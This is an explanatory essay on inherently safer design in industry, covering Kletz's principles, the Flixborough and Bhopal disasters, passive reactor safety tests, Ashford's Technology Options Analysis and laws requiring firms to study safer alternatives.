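Chemical engineers developed inherently safer design in response to sudden accidents such as a burst tank, for which von Gleich's scale is a poor guide. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, who worked for the British company ICI, gave a lecture entitled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published the following year. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE 2012), he asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic material, whether they could use something less dangerous, and whether processes had to run so hot or at such high pressure. He thought designers had usually accepted whatever stock the process seemed to require without considering its size.

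### The Flixborough explosion

Kletz was responding to a 1974 explosion at Flixborough, in the east of England, where Nypro made a raw material for nylon. Air bubbled through hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a row of six reactors. The cyclohexane was at 155°C, according to the official inquiry report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975). It boils at about 81°C at atmospheric pressure, so only the pressure in the reactors kept it liquid, and any that escaped would turn at once to vapour and spray.

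Only about 6% of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass through the reactors, so to convert 6 tonnes, the plant had to send through 100 tonnes and recycle the other 94. If half had reacted on each pass, 12 tonnes would have been enough. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz remarks that most of the material was getting a series of "free rides", which made the process inefficient as well as hazardous.

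In March 1974 one reactor cracked. Engineers removed it and bridged the gap with a bent pipe, whose design they sketched in chalk on the workshop floor. They did not calculate whether the pipe, or the flexible bellows at each end of it, could withstand the forces on them. On 1 June the assembly failed. *Temporary Reactor Bypass Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2023) puts the release at 30 tonnes. The cloud exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. The explosion happened on a Saturday, and many more people would have been there on a working day.

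The inquiry spent a good part of its 70 days of hearings on which pipe had failed first. It rejected the theory that a smaller pipe nearby failed first, but HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* still says that a fire there may have caused the rupture. The sequence matters for pipe design but has little bearing on Kletz's question, because the hot cyclohexane would have escaped either way. Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, accept that the bypass was the main cause, but point out that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less cyclohexane, if the liquid had been below its normal boiling point, or if the control room had been further away.

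The Department of Employment inquiry found no unacceptable risk in the original plant and thought the same combination of errors very unlikely to happen again. That is probably true, but it offers little reassurance if a different combination could release the same 30 tonnes. In a 2009 article, which Purdum quotes in *Fast Facts Podcast*, Kletz complained that the inquiry had not thought of keeping a smaller amount of hazardous material. This is a little unfair, because the inquiry's report suggests that spending money "on making the original plant safer" might often achieve more than elaborate safety systems would. But its detailed recommendations were about modifications, testing and management.

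### Four ways to reduce a hazard

Engineers now usually sum up Kletz's approach in four verbs: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means using less of the dangerous material. Reactors offer the most room for this, because many reactions are slow and the liquid has to sit in a large vessel while they finish. Kletz suggests replacing the vessel with a long, thin tube. In theory a tube 5 centimetres across can carry 20,000 tonnes a year, and 100 metres of it would hold only about 0.2 cubic metres. If the tube breaks, its narrow bore limits how fast the liquid can escape, and an operator can stop the leak by closing a valve.

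Substitution means using something less dangerous. A waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Sulphuric acid corrodes equipment, is harmful if it spills, and could contaminate the supply if a valve stuck open. Excess carbon dioxide does no such damage because it won't dissolve.

Moderation means using the same material in a less dangerous state, for example diluted or cold. Ammonia stays liquid at −33°C without being pressurised, so it evaporates more slowly from a leaking refrigerated tank than from a pressurised one. AIChE counts dynamite as an early example of this approach, because Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by soaking it into an inert material.

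Simplifying a design removes parts and tasks that can go wrong. An operator can see the level of a non-flammable liquid in a translucent plastic tank, and so doesn't depend on a gauge. At one plant, two valves that had to be operated together were on different floors, so the job took two people, who could misunderstand each other. Engineers removed that risk by moving one valve next to the other so that one person could operate both.

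Kletz called these principles aims and did not expect all of them to work everywhere. He also did not want to ban large stocks of hazardous material. He was sure that good design and operation could control them when a plant really needed them.

### What has to work for people to stay safe

Safety measures differ in what has to go right during an accident. The pesticide factory's evacuation plan is a procedural measure, which works only if somebody raises the alarm and the villagers know where to go. The scrubber is an active measure, because its pumps must start and it must have enough chemical to neutralise the vapour. The second wall is a passive measure, which must be sound but doesn't need anything to move or anyone to act. The new chemistry is an inherent measure. It eliminates the liquid, so nothing has to work during an accident to protect the villagers from it.

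Passive and inherent measures are easy to confuse, and Kletz uses fire protection to show the difference. Insulation on a steel beam is a passive measure. It works without anyone switching it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. If the factory stops using flammable material, that is an inherent measure, and a crew cannot undo it by accident.

The boundaries between the four kinds of measure are not sharp. According to AIChE, it doesn't matter whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is called inherently safer or is said to have a passive safeguard, as long as the design is suitable. That seems right for an engineer, but the distinction matters more where a law requires companies to look for inherently safer designs, because a company might then relabel an existing wall as one. AIChE also thinks a plant needs all four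 kinds of measure, since no process is free of every hazard.

### The tank at Bhopal

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very toxic liquid that evaporates easily, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the release at over 40 tons.

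MIC was an intermediate that the plant made from phosgene and methylamine, then combined with 1-naphthol to make the insecticide carbaryl. A stock of MIC let one half of the plant run while the other was stopped.

Water got into one of the tanks and reacted with the MIC. The mixture heated up until the pressure forced vapour out through the vents. The plant had several defences against this.

| Safeguard | Kind | What went wrong |
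|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration to keep the MIC cold | Active | Managers had shut it down months earlier |
| Scrubber to neutralise vapour | Active | It was on standby and too small for so large a release |
| Flare to burn vapour | Active | Workers had disconnected it for repairs |
| Water jets to knock down vapour | Active | They did not reach high enough |
| Spare tank to take the overflow | Procedural | Operators did not use it |

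These failures had a common cause, as in the power cut at the pesticide factory. The pesticide was selling badly, the unit that made MIC was idle, and the same management had let the equipment run down.

People still disagree about how water got into the methyl isocyanate (MIC) tank at Bhopal. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by an employee, while others blamed workers who were washing out pipes nearby. If Union Carbide is right, a risk analyst who left sabotage off the list of possible causes would have underestimated the danger. If the plant had stored almost no MIC, neither cause could have produced a disaster on that scale.

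According to Purdum, Kletz thought the plant could have used the MIC as it was made. The worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of "a hundred tons from a tank". His hundred tons is more than twice the release that the National Research Council reports, but a few kilograms is far less than either figure. The drawback is that without a stock, a fault in either half of the plant stops both, so operators have to shut down and restart more often. Restarts can be dangerous, and Flixborough exploded while its operators were restarting the plant.

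The other possibility was to change the order of the reactions. Combining phosgene with 1-naphthol first and adding methylamine afterwards produces carbaryl without making MIC. The raw materials are the same, so this route still uses phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. A company can reduce that hazard by making phosgene only as it needs it, as some fine-chemical plants do, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*.

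Kletz reports that many companies drastically cut their stocks of MIC and similar intermediates after Bhopal. Some large tanks remained. In 2008 an explosion killed two employees at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, and debris hit a 6,700-gallon MIC tank about 70 feet away. The National Research Council describes the steel "blast mat" that protected the tank. The MIC did not escape, but the safety of people nearby depended on this passive safeguard.

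### Reactors that cool themselves

Nuclear engineers can't remove the hazardous material, because it is the fuel, but they can change what happens when the cooling stops. After a shutdown, radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of what the reactor made at full power. Most water-cooled reactors need pumps to remove this heat. Kletz points out that at Three Mile Island, the American plant that had a serious accident in 1979, the layout of the pipes prevented the water from circulating by convection. In newer layouts, he writes, convection alone can remove 25% of the heat produced at full power, about four times what is needed after a shutdown.

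On 3 April 1986 engineers in Idaho tested how well such features could protect a reactor. Their Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small reactor cooled by liquid sodium, was running at its full thermal power of 62.5 megawatts. They disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main pumps. The hottest sodium reached about 700°C within minutes, well below its boiling point of 883°C, and then cooled. As the core heated it expanded, so more neutrons escaped and the chain reaction died down. Convection carried away the remaining heat. Later that day they returned the reactor to full power and cut off the system that removed heat from the sodium. The sodium warmed by some tens of degrees and the power again fell close to zero. Neither test damaged the fuel.

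China's HTR-PM, a demonstration plant in Shandong province, has two helium-cooled reactors that each produce up to 250 megawatts of heat. Their fuel is coated particles inside graphite balls. In August and September 2023, engineers ran each reactor in turn at 200 megawatts and then cut off its powered cooling, with no emergency cooling to replace it. The heat passed through the graphite and the vessel wall to the surroundings. Temperatures settled within about a day and a half, well below the fuel's design limit of 1,620°C.

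These are impressive results for one hazard, a reactor overheating after it loses its cooling. The tests did not cover a broken vessel, an attack, or a sudden surge in the chain reaction. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and air or steam that got into the HTR-PM's core could corrode the hot graphite. Both designs also produce radioactive waste, a limitation Kletz noted in the inherently safer reactors of his day.

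The results also depend on the reactor's size. At 6% of full power, a 200-megawatt reactor has to lose 12 megawatts of heat just after it shuts down, while a 3,000-megawatt reactor, typical of large power stations, has to lose 180. A larger core has less surface for each tonne of fuel, so it loses heat less easily through the wall. Matching the large reactor's output would take fifteen of the small ones, each with its own equipment to inspect.

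### Why engineers say "safer"

Engineers say "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe" because a design can remove one hazard but leave or add others. AIChE says that calling a technology inherently safer makes sense only for a specific hazard or group of hazards, and doubts that any technology will ever be inherently safer in every respect. Some hazards can't be removed because they are what makes the product useful, such as the flammability of petrol.

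The principles can also conflict with each other. A smaller reactor may have to run hotter, so minimising can conflict with moderating. Refrigerating ammonia moderates it but adds compressors that can leak or break down. A smaller tank may need more deliveries.

Suppose the factory uses 400 tonnes of its toxic liquid a year, and 1 delivery in 10,000 spills its whole load. With a large tank, the factory takes 20 deliveries of 20 tonnes a year and can expect one spill every 500 years. With a small tank, it takes 200 deliveries of 2 tonnes and can expect one every 50 years. The average amount spilled is the same, 40 kilograms a year. If the vapour from 2 tonnes would disperse before it reached the village, the small loads are much safer for the villagers. If 2 tonnes would kill as many people as 20, delivery spills would kill ten times as many people on average with the small loads, though the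 factory must still weigh this against the danger from the larger tank.

Several researchers have tried to settle such conflicts with a score. Anna-Mari Heikkilä published one of the better-known indices in 1999, for engineers comparing processes before designing a plant in detail. Each process receives penalty points, so a lower total is better. Toxicity can add up to 6 points, the quantity of material up to 5, corrosiveness up to 2, and flammability, temperature and pressure up to 4 each. With the other items, the maximum is 53.

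The index makes engineers look at every item, but nothing in chemistry shows that the worst toxicity should count for 6 points and the worst corrosion for 2, and much can depend on these weights.

| | Toxic route | Flammable route |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 6 | 2 |
| Quantity | 1 | 3 |
| Flammability | 2 | 4 |
| Temperature and pressure | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 11 |
| Total if toxicity counts one and a half times | 13 | 12 |

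The toxic route ranks ahead by one point, then behind by one point after a change few people could call unreasonable. An engineer should therefore try several sets of weights, as in a risk assessment, and trust the ranking only if it stays the same.

### Failures that nobody has listed

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, defends inherent safety without relying on risk scores. A risk assessment covers only the failures that analysts have listed, as van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues (2021) also note in *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*. Hansson argues that inherent safety and safety margins protect people against unlisted failures too. For example, a beam that is expected to carry 5 tonnes but built to hold 10 gives some protection against a heavier load, a poor batch of steel, an error in the builder's formula, and causes the builder never thought of.

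Hansson gives the example of a ship that its builder considers practically unsinkable. A calculation shows that lifeboats would cost too much for the few lives they would be expected to save. Hansson would keep the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in a million, but there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the calculation contains a serious mistake and the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of sinking is then about 11 in a million, and the possible mistake accounts for about 10 of those 11.

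Flixborough fits his argument well. The inquiry found that nobody involved in designing or building the plant had imagined that a major disaster could happen in an instant, and no list of possible failures would have included a pipe designed from a chalk sketch. A smaller stock of cyclohexane would still have limited the damage. Reducing a hazard, however, protects only against harm from that hazard. Using less cyclohexane limits the damage from a faulty pipe, a lightning strike or a saboteur, but does nothing about a waste product that turns out to cause cancer.

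The main objection is that a designer who has to rank several options still needs some idea of risk. She can choose without an estimate if one design has less of every known hazard and costs no more, but usually there is no such design. One coolant burns and another is poisonous, or one process needs a large tank and another needs many deliveries, and she can't work out which will hurt more people from the amount of each hazard alone. She also has to decide how large a safety margin to pay for, since the builder could have made his beam strong enough for 20 tonnes or for 50. Even the case for lifeboats relies on a guess about how often risk calculations are wrong.

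This objection is correct, but it limits Hansson's argument more than it refutes it. He considers calculation useful but does not think it should settle the decision. A designer can often rank options with much rougher estimates than she would need to prove one of them safe. For example, she does not need failure rates to prefer a few kilograms of MIC to 40 tons.

Choosing between designs that are closer in safety requires a judgement about risk. Kletz championed Higee, a compact rotating machine that replaces tall distillation columns and holds far less liquid. He admitted that it has more moving parts than the columns, but he expected it to make plants significantly safer "on balance", a judgement he made without quantifying the risk. Plant managers doubted that the machine was reliable, and few bought one. They may have been too cautious, but unfamiliar equipment can fail in ways that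 nobody has listed. Kletz suggested that the large companies each buy one or two to find out how well they worked, and charge them to the whole firm instead of a single project.

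## How does Technology Options Analysis work?

Kletz could recommend safer equipment but couldn't make companies look for it. Nicholas Ashford, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed a search procedure called Technology Options Analysis. A firm or regulator starts from the job a process does, searches for other ways to do it, and compares them with the process in use.

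### Adding safeguards or changing the process

Ashford objects that people who assess a technology usually ask only how dangerous it is. An assessor who visits the pesticide factory will study the tank, find its weak points and recommend a better scrubber or a stronger valve. She is unlikely to recommend a different way of making the pesticide, because looking for one is not part of her assignment. Ashford (2012) argues in *Reducing Physical Hazards* that risk assessments therefore tend to lead to additions to the existing process rather than a different process.

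Ashford, Gobbell and colleagues (1993), in *The Encouragement of Technological Change for Preventing Chemical Accidents*, call such additions "secondary prevention" and inherently safer design "primary prevention."

Ashford thinks primary prevention would achieve more than safeguards, partly because an accident can disable the safeguards. A firm that trusts its safeguards may also expand production beyond what they can handle. The failed safeguards at Bhopal support his view, but one disaster isn't enough to estimate how many ordinary accidents new processes would prevent.

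Firms have several reasons to leave a process alone. Ashford says that they don't pay the full cost of injuries and carry too little insurance. Serious accidents are also so rare that a firm may never see any result from spending money to prevent one. American fines gave firms little reason to reconsider. The median fine after a death or serious injury at work in 1990 was $890, according to *Chemical Accidents* (1994), a summary of the 1993 study in the campaign newsletter Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly. Official programmes did little to change this. Legal Planet's *An Ounce of Prevention* (2014) describes the main American chemical safety programmes as historically closer to cure than prevention.

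### The steps

Ashford worked out the details with Gerard Zwetsloot, a Dutch safety researcher. Their 1999 paper, *Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in European Firms*, lists 17 steps, from winning managers' support to reviewing the results.

The team first audits the plant to find where it most needs a safer technology. Then it asks what each material, machine and process is for. Ashford and Zwetsloot's example is a firm that casts metal screws, plates them and cleans off the grease with a solvent, which may be flammable. If the team describes the last job as cleaning with solvent, it will probably look for a less flammable solvent, but if it describes the job as producing a grease-free screw, it may also consider hot water and detergent.

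Next the team searches for alternatives by brainstorming and then consulting suppliers, trade unions, other firms, researchers and databases. Ashford wants the search to include technologies that still need to be developed. How far the firm has to look depends on which part of the plant it wants to change. It can probably buy another cleaning method, but changing the plating may require a process it has never used, and a safer way to cast the screws may not exist yet. Ashford expects firms to resist changes to casting most, because casting is their core technology.

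The team then combines the promising ideas into two or three complete designs and roughly compares their costs, safety and environmental effects. It also checks whether any design would introduce a new hazard. Finally, it makes a recommendation to the managers, who decide.

None of the 17 steps requires the managers to explain why they reject a better option. A regulator who made the analysis compulsory would need to add this requirement, because otherwise managers could ignore the report.

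### Why a comparison needs less data

In a paper that Freytag, Jakl and colleagues published in *The Role of Precaution in Chemicals Policy*, Ashford argues that the analysis team only has to show that one technology is better or worse than another in cost, safety, ecological effects and so on, without measuring everything in absolute terms.

Suppose both the old process and the new one depend on the same kind of seal, which fails *f* times a year. When it fails, the old process leaks 10 tonnes of solvent and the new one leaks 1 tonne. On average the old process leaks 10*f* tonnes a year and the new one *f* tonnes. The new process leaks a tenth as much whatever *f* is, so nobody needs to estimate *f* to compare them.

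If the new process has a different seal, which fails *g* times a year, the unknown failure rates no longer cancel out. The new process still leaks less on average as long as *g* is less than 10*f*. An engineer may not know how often either seal fails but still be confident that the new one fails less than ten times as often as the old one. But if the new process leaks less solvent and injures more workers, comparing the seals can't show which process is better.

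### Listing the effects instead of adding them up

Ashford addresses such conflicts with trade-off analysis. Like cost-benefit analysis, it starts with a table of a policy's effects. The rows are the groups affected: producers, workers, consumers and everyone else. The columns are economic effects, health and safety effects, and environmental effects.

A cost-benefit analyst then converts all the entries to money and adds them up, discounting effects more the later they occur. At 4% a year, a death in 30 years counts for 31% as much as a death now. In trade-off analysis, which Ashford calls "accountability rather than accounting", the analyst leaves the money in pounds and the deaths as deaths, and states when each effect will occur and how uncertain it is. Elected or otherwise accountable officials then make the choice.

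In *Implementing A Precautionary Approach in Decisions Affecting Health, Safety, and the Environment*, Ashford (2002) keeps risk assessment as one of the inputs to the table. He also recommends the approach for well-known risks when one group bears the costs of an activity and another gets the benefits.

Officials who use the table still have to weigh deaths against money, and they may do it inconsistently without noticing. For example, they might refuse to spend £1 million to save a life on the roads but spend £20 million to save one at a factory. Ashford replies that when uncertainties are large and fairness matters, there is no uniquely correct ranking to be consistent with. That is a good reason not to let a single total decide, but an analyst could still print the total below the table as a check.

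### A waterworks that uses chlorine gas

Suppose a town council owns a waterworks that supplies 50,000 households and uses 50 kilograms of chlorine a day. The chlorine arrives as a liquefied gas in 900-kilogram cylinders, and the waterworks stores up to two at a time. Chlorine gas is heavier than air and damages the lungs, so a ruptured cylinder could kill people in nearby streets.

The council first has to define what the chlorine is for. It kills microbes at the treatment works, and a little stays in the water to protect it on the way to people's taps. Ultraviolet light does the first job but not the second, so it can't fully replace chlorine on its own.

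The team finds three alternatives that do both. The works could buy concentrated bleach, a solution of sodium hypochlorite. It could make weak bleach itself by passing electricity through salt water. Or it could kill the microbes with ultraviolet light and add a small dose of concentrated bleach for the pipes. The costs in the table are invented, and the last row spreads the price of the equipment over 20 years without interest.

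| | Chlorine gas (in use) | Concentrated bleach | Weak bleach made on site | Ultraviolet and some bleach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Up to 1,800 kg of toxic gas nearby | Toxic gas if somebody mixes the bleach with acid | Very little danger | As for concentrated bleach, but from a smaller tank |
| Workers | Must change gas cylinders | Handle a corrosive liquid | Must vent 1.4 kg of hydrogen a day | Handle less of the corrosive liquid |
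| People along the road | 10 loads of chlorine a year | 15 loads of bleach | 4 loads of salt | 6 small loads of bleach |
| Water quality | Some parasites survive | Some parasites survive | Some parasites survive | Kills those parasites too |
| New equipment | None | £150,000 | £600,000 | £500,000 |
| Running cost a year | £60,000 | £90,000 | £50,000 | £70,000 |
| Yearly cost per household | £1.20 | £1.95 | £1.60 | £1.90 |

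The council can rule out concentrated bleach without accident statistics, because making weak bleach on site is cheaper, needs fewer deliveries and leaves less material that could hurt the neighbours. Its one disadvantage is that it produces hydrogen, which can explode if it collects indoors, but engineers know how to vent a small, steady flow.

Keeping the gas or making bleach is a harder choice. The change would cost £20,000 a year more. A cost-benefit analyst might suppose that a ruptured cylinder would kill 20 people and value each life at £2 million, which makes £40 million. The change is then worth it if a cylinder ruptures more often than

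20,000 / 40,000,000 = 0.0005 times a year,

or once in 2,000 years. If one competent team estimates once in 500 years and another once in 10,000, which would be a modest disagreement by the standards of the ammonia exercise, they will give the council opposite advice.

Councillors can see from the table that each household would pay 40p a year to remove a danger to a few streets. Many would find this an easy decision, but they still need a rough idea of the risk. If a cylinder ruptured only once in a million years, the town would be spending £1 billion for each life saved, and the money would do more good almost anywhere else.

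Ultraviolet light would cost each household another 30p a year. It is worth considering if the parasites are common in the town's river, but it would leave some concentrated bleach at the works. The council can't decide whether to use it by comparing hazards alone.

A business might never consider these questions. Making bleach would save £10,000 a year in running costs, so the £600,000 of equipment would take 60 years to pay for itself. Managers who expect their money back within two years would reject it at once, because the main benefit goes to the neighbours.

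### O'Brien's alternatives assessment

Mary O'Brien, an American botanist and environmental campaigner, proposed a similar method in her book *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000). She imagines a woman on the bank of an icy river. Several risk assessors show the woman their calculations and tell her it is safe enough to wade across, but the woman refuses because there is a bridge upstream.

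In alternatives assessment, people set out a full range of reasonable options, then the advantages and disadvantages of each. Ashford would agree with this, but his emphasis differs from O'Brien's. O'Brien starts from the ethical claim that it is wrong to decide how much harm is acceptable when a reasonable alternative would avoid it. She wants the public to help choose the options, including some that no engineer at the plant would suggest, such as doing without the product. Ashford is more concerned with getting firms to adopt or invent better technology.

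O'Brien's method is better suited to deciding whether a town needs a pesticide factory, and Ashford's to deciding how the factory should make the pesticide. Both work best when a safer option exists. If every option is dangerous, decision-makers still need risk assessment, but it should cover all the options and not just the one first proposed.

### Four plants in the Netherlands and Greece

Ashford and Zwetsloot tried their method with three companies in 1997 and 1998, after considerable effort to persuade them. *The Feasibility of Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in Industrial Firms* (Zwetsloot and Ashford, 2002) reports the results. In the Netherlands, the steelmaker Hoogovens offered a plant that recycles hydrochloric acid, and the chemical company DSM offered a department that stores and distributes hydrocarbons. In Greece, Unilever's edible-oil company ELAIS offered its existing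 factory and a planned refinery.

The Dutch researchers held workshops where operators, engineers and maintenance staff looked for options together with help from an outside expert. In Greece, the consultants did most of the searching themselves, largely in the technical literature.

| Plant | Who searched | Options found | Clearly carried out by the time of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogovens acid plant | Staff and researchers | 10 | A filter, safety cameras, operator training and new work instructions |
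| DSM logistics | Staff and researchers | 11 | Cooperation between departments |
| ELAIS, existing factory | Mainly consultants | 6 | A closed funnel for handling a hazardous catalyst |
| ELAIS, planned refinery | Mainly consultants | 9 | None |

Zwetsloot and Ashford count nine of the 36 options as carried out. The other three are presumably among the changes to valves, pressures and settings that DSM had adopted in its action plan. They judged 26 of the 36 economically feasible, and most of these would pay for themselves within two years. Most of the savings would come from fewer breakdowns and repairs, because accidents were so rare that preventing them would save little.

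These figures are encouraging for cheap improvements, but none of the companies replaced a hazardous process. The three options that the researchers judged unaffordable were all replacements: a new process for recycling the acid, a larger compressor and an enzyme catalyst. Two of them were close to what Ashford means by primary prevention. The short payback times are therefore weak evidence of what primary prevention costs.

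The consultants' most promising idea for the planned refinery was to purify the oil by distilling it in a high vacuum. This method was already widely used by other firms and would have removed the need for a flammable solvent. ELAIS turned it down for financial reasons, although the researchers had found it feasible. Requiring ELAIS to explain its refusal would have been useful, since an outsider can't tell which side had the better figures.

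A company can reject a safety option when one unit would have to pay for it and another would benefit. At DSM, cooling an incoming hydrocarbon from 40°C to 25°C would have relieved an overloaded cooling system, but the company rejected the option because a different unit would have had to pay for the equipment.

Hoogovens reported 13 environmental incidents in the first half of 1997 and one in the second half, when the search had begun but most of the changes were not yet in place. The researchers credit the workshops, which gave staff a better understanding of the plant. That is plausible, but some improvement was likely anyway because the first half of 1997 was unusually bad. The plant had reported only seven incidents in all of 1996. The study did not compare the plant with a similar one that held no workshops.

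### Who should run the search?

A firm that searches for alternatives to its own process may not look very hard. Ashford warns that regulators who rely on industry's suggestions may miss better technologies. His example is the Montreal Protocol, which let the CFC producers DuPont and ICI promote their own substitutes, HCFCs. He thinks a stricter agreement would have led to better substitutes. In *Government and Environmental Innovation in Europe and North America*, Ashford also doubts that polluting firms can transform themselves through dialogue and better management alone.

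The European trials suggest that leaving the search to outsiders also has a drawback. The Greek consultants found bolder options than the Dutch workshops did, but the staff had taken little part in the search and felt no attachment to the results. Some saw no need to change what already worked. With only four plants, nobody can separate the effect of the search from differences in national business culture or equipment age.

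Zwetsloot and Ashford recommend using outside experts for the audit, the brainstorming and the literature search and, at existing plants, involving the staff throughout. This advice is sensible, but the Dutch plants roughly followed it and still ended up with filters and training, since even a good search can't make a firm scrap working equipment.

### Secret processes and untested ones

Outsiders also need to know how the present process works, but firms guard that knowledge. The people in charge of the planned Greek refinery withheld relevant information from the researchers because the refinery's process was new and confidential. American firms have to disclose what toxic substances they hold and release, but Ashford notes that outsiders can't judge the chance of an accident without details of the process.

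Ashford and Zwetsloot propose public databases of safer technologies and want the analysis to be compulsory for particularly hazardous operations. Databases would help a team find alternatives, but not compare them with a secret process. For that comparison, someone independent, perhaps an inspector, has to see the process and keep the details confidential.

The opposite problem arises with technologies that nobody has used yet. Suppose a supplier tells the council that its new electrodes can make disinfectant from the traces of salt already in river water, for £1 a household and with no deliveries. On paper this beats every option in the table, but the council would be comparing a supplier's untested claims with a works whose faults are known. Two of the nine options for the Greek refinery were of this kind, "probably feasible" but not tested in industrial production. The chairs of the conference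 whose papers Freytag and colleagues collected also warned that alternatives to a suspect chemical are often less well documented than the chemical itself.

Ashford and Zwetsloot's check for new hazards is a partial answer, because no team can check for hazards that nobody has thought of. The check seems to have worked in at least one case. The researchers considered replacing the flammable solvent with carbon dioxide to extract impurities from the oil, but decided that this was not inherently safer because it conflicted with the principle of keeping conditions moderate.

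Because new technologies sometimes fail, Ashford also suggests that governments give firms more time after an honest failure or share the financial loss. Sharing the loss protects the firm but not the people who live nearby or drink the water. Extra time helps those people more, because the council could run the electrodes at one small pumping station for a year before giving up its old equipment.

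## Did legal duties to look for safer options reduce harm or move it?

Several governments have required firms to look for safer alternatives, as Ashford and Zwetsloot wanted for the most hazardous operations. Some of these laws only require a firm to study its options, while others also put some pressure on it to adopt one.

| Law | Who must study the options | Must they adopt one? | Who checks |
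|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1989 | Larger users of listed toxic chemicals | No | A planner certified by the state |
| Contra Costa County, California, 1999 | Refineries and chemical plants | Yes, where feasible | County inspectors |
| REACH authorisation, European Union | Firms that want to go on using a listed substance | They must stop unless they get permission | An EU agency, then the European Commission |
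| New Jersey, 2008 | Plants with large stocks of extremely hazardous chemicals | No, but they must justify rejecting an option | State officials |
| US federal rule, 2024 | Refineries and chemical plants | Some must adopt at least one safety measure | Federal inspectors |

### Massachusetts

Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act applies to factories and some other businesses that have at least ten full-time employees and use more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The state environment department's *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (MassDEP, 2026) describes their duties. Every year the businesses report what they use and pay a fee. Every two years they write a plan, for which they identify ways to use or waste less of the chemical and work out which would save money. They don't have to make any of these changes or send the plan to the state, although officials audit several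 plans a year.

Reported use fell from 1.2 billion pounds in 1990 to 561 million in 2024, and releases at the sites fell from 21 million pounds to 1.8 million. The list of chemicals changed over that time, so the department measures progress from 2007, using only chemicals and industries whose reporting rules have stayed the same. On this measure, use fell by 53%, or by 71% after adjusting for reported growth in production.

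A good part of the 53% reduction came from the closure of one plastics company, Styrolution, which accounted for more than a quarter of reported use in 2007 and stopped operating in the state in 2014. Without it, the reduction is about 37% at most. The adjustment for production doesn't correct for closures, apparently because a closed plant no longer reports its output. Between 2014 and 2015, reported use fell by 26% but the production index fell by only 1%. If Styrolution's customers bought the same plastic from a factory in another state, the chemical use moved there.

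The Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Most Recent Progress on Toxics Use Reduction* leaves out Styrolution's use and still shows an overall reduction up to 2019, so closures don't explain all of it. But federal air-pollution rules also became stricter after 1990, and the fees pay for training, grants and technical assistance (Toxics Use Reduction Institute, 2026). The totals therefore don't show how much the duty to plan achieved by itself.

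Firms also seem to have contained chemicals more than they replaced them. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Massachusetts Industries Show Significant Declines in the Use and Release of Carcinogens* (2013) reports that over two decades the use of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 32% and releases by 93%. Some of the waste may have been sent off site instead of eliminated. From 2007 to 2024, annual releases at the sites fell by 4.6 million pounds, while annual shipments to outside waste handlers rose by 1.6 million. Even if firms would otherwise have released all of that extra waste on site, the shift would explain only about a third of the drop in releases.

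The totals measure the weight of listed chemicals, not the harm they cause. A workshop that replaces a listed solvent with an unlisted one therefore counts as a success, however toxic the new solvent is.

The Massachusetts record is still the best evidence that a duty to study options can be useful without a duty to adopt them. As in the European trials, a firm that finds a money-saving option has its own reason to adopt it. A duty to study is probably less effective at getting firms to adopt options that mainly benefit the neighbours.

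### New Jersey and Contra Costa

New Jersey requires plants to send their reviews of inherently safer technology to the state and to explain why they consider an option infeasible. Ashford and Zwetsloot's procedure lacked this step. But plants don't have to adopt the options they find feasible.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed its conclusions about the results. In 2019 it compared places that had such reviews with the rest of the country, found that their accident rates were no lower, and dropped a national duty to study alternatives. In 2022, after New Jersey officials commented, it decided that the state had too few accidents to support any conclusion. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to cut back the 2024 rule, puts the state's total at zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries.

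EPA was right in 2022, because the accident record doesn't show whether New Jersey's law works. Suppose the state would have averaged ten accidents a decade without the reviews, and the reviews prevented three, leaving seven. Even if the reviews had no effect, there would be about a 22% chance of seeing seven or fewer accidents in a decade.

Contra Costa County, east of San Francisco, goes further than New Jersey. Its ordinance requires refineries and chemical plants to adopt inherently safer systems as far as feasible and to document their reasons when they don't. Richmond, a city in the county, passed its own version. In August 2012 a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery there and started a fire, after which about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that some Chevron staff had recommended more inspections or a more resistant steel, but that the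 company had not acted effectively on their advice.

The fire shows how much the ordinance's effect depends on who decides what is feasible. The ordinance may still have prevented other fires, so this one doesn't show that it failed. The county and the city strengthened their rules afterwards.

### Authorisation under REACH

Under REACH, once the EU has listed a substance for authorisation, firms must stop using it by a set date unless the European Commission permits them to continue. Applicants submit an analysis of alternatives, which committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) review. If an applicant can't show that it adequately controls the risk, the Commission may permit the use only if the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

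The Commission has sometimes accepted weak evidence on alternatives. In 2016 it authorised lead chromate pigments for paint, although Sweden argued that safer pigments were already on the market. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2019 because the Commission had not properly established that no alternatives were available. The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2021. The duty to adopt an alternative therefore depends on officials' willingness to question applicants' claims.

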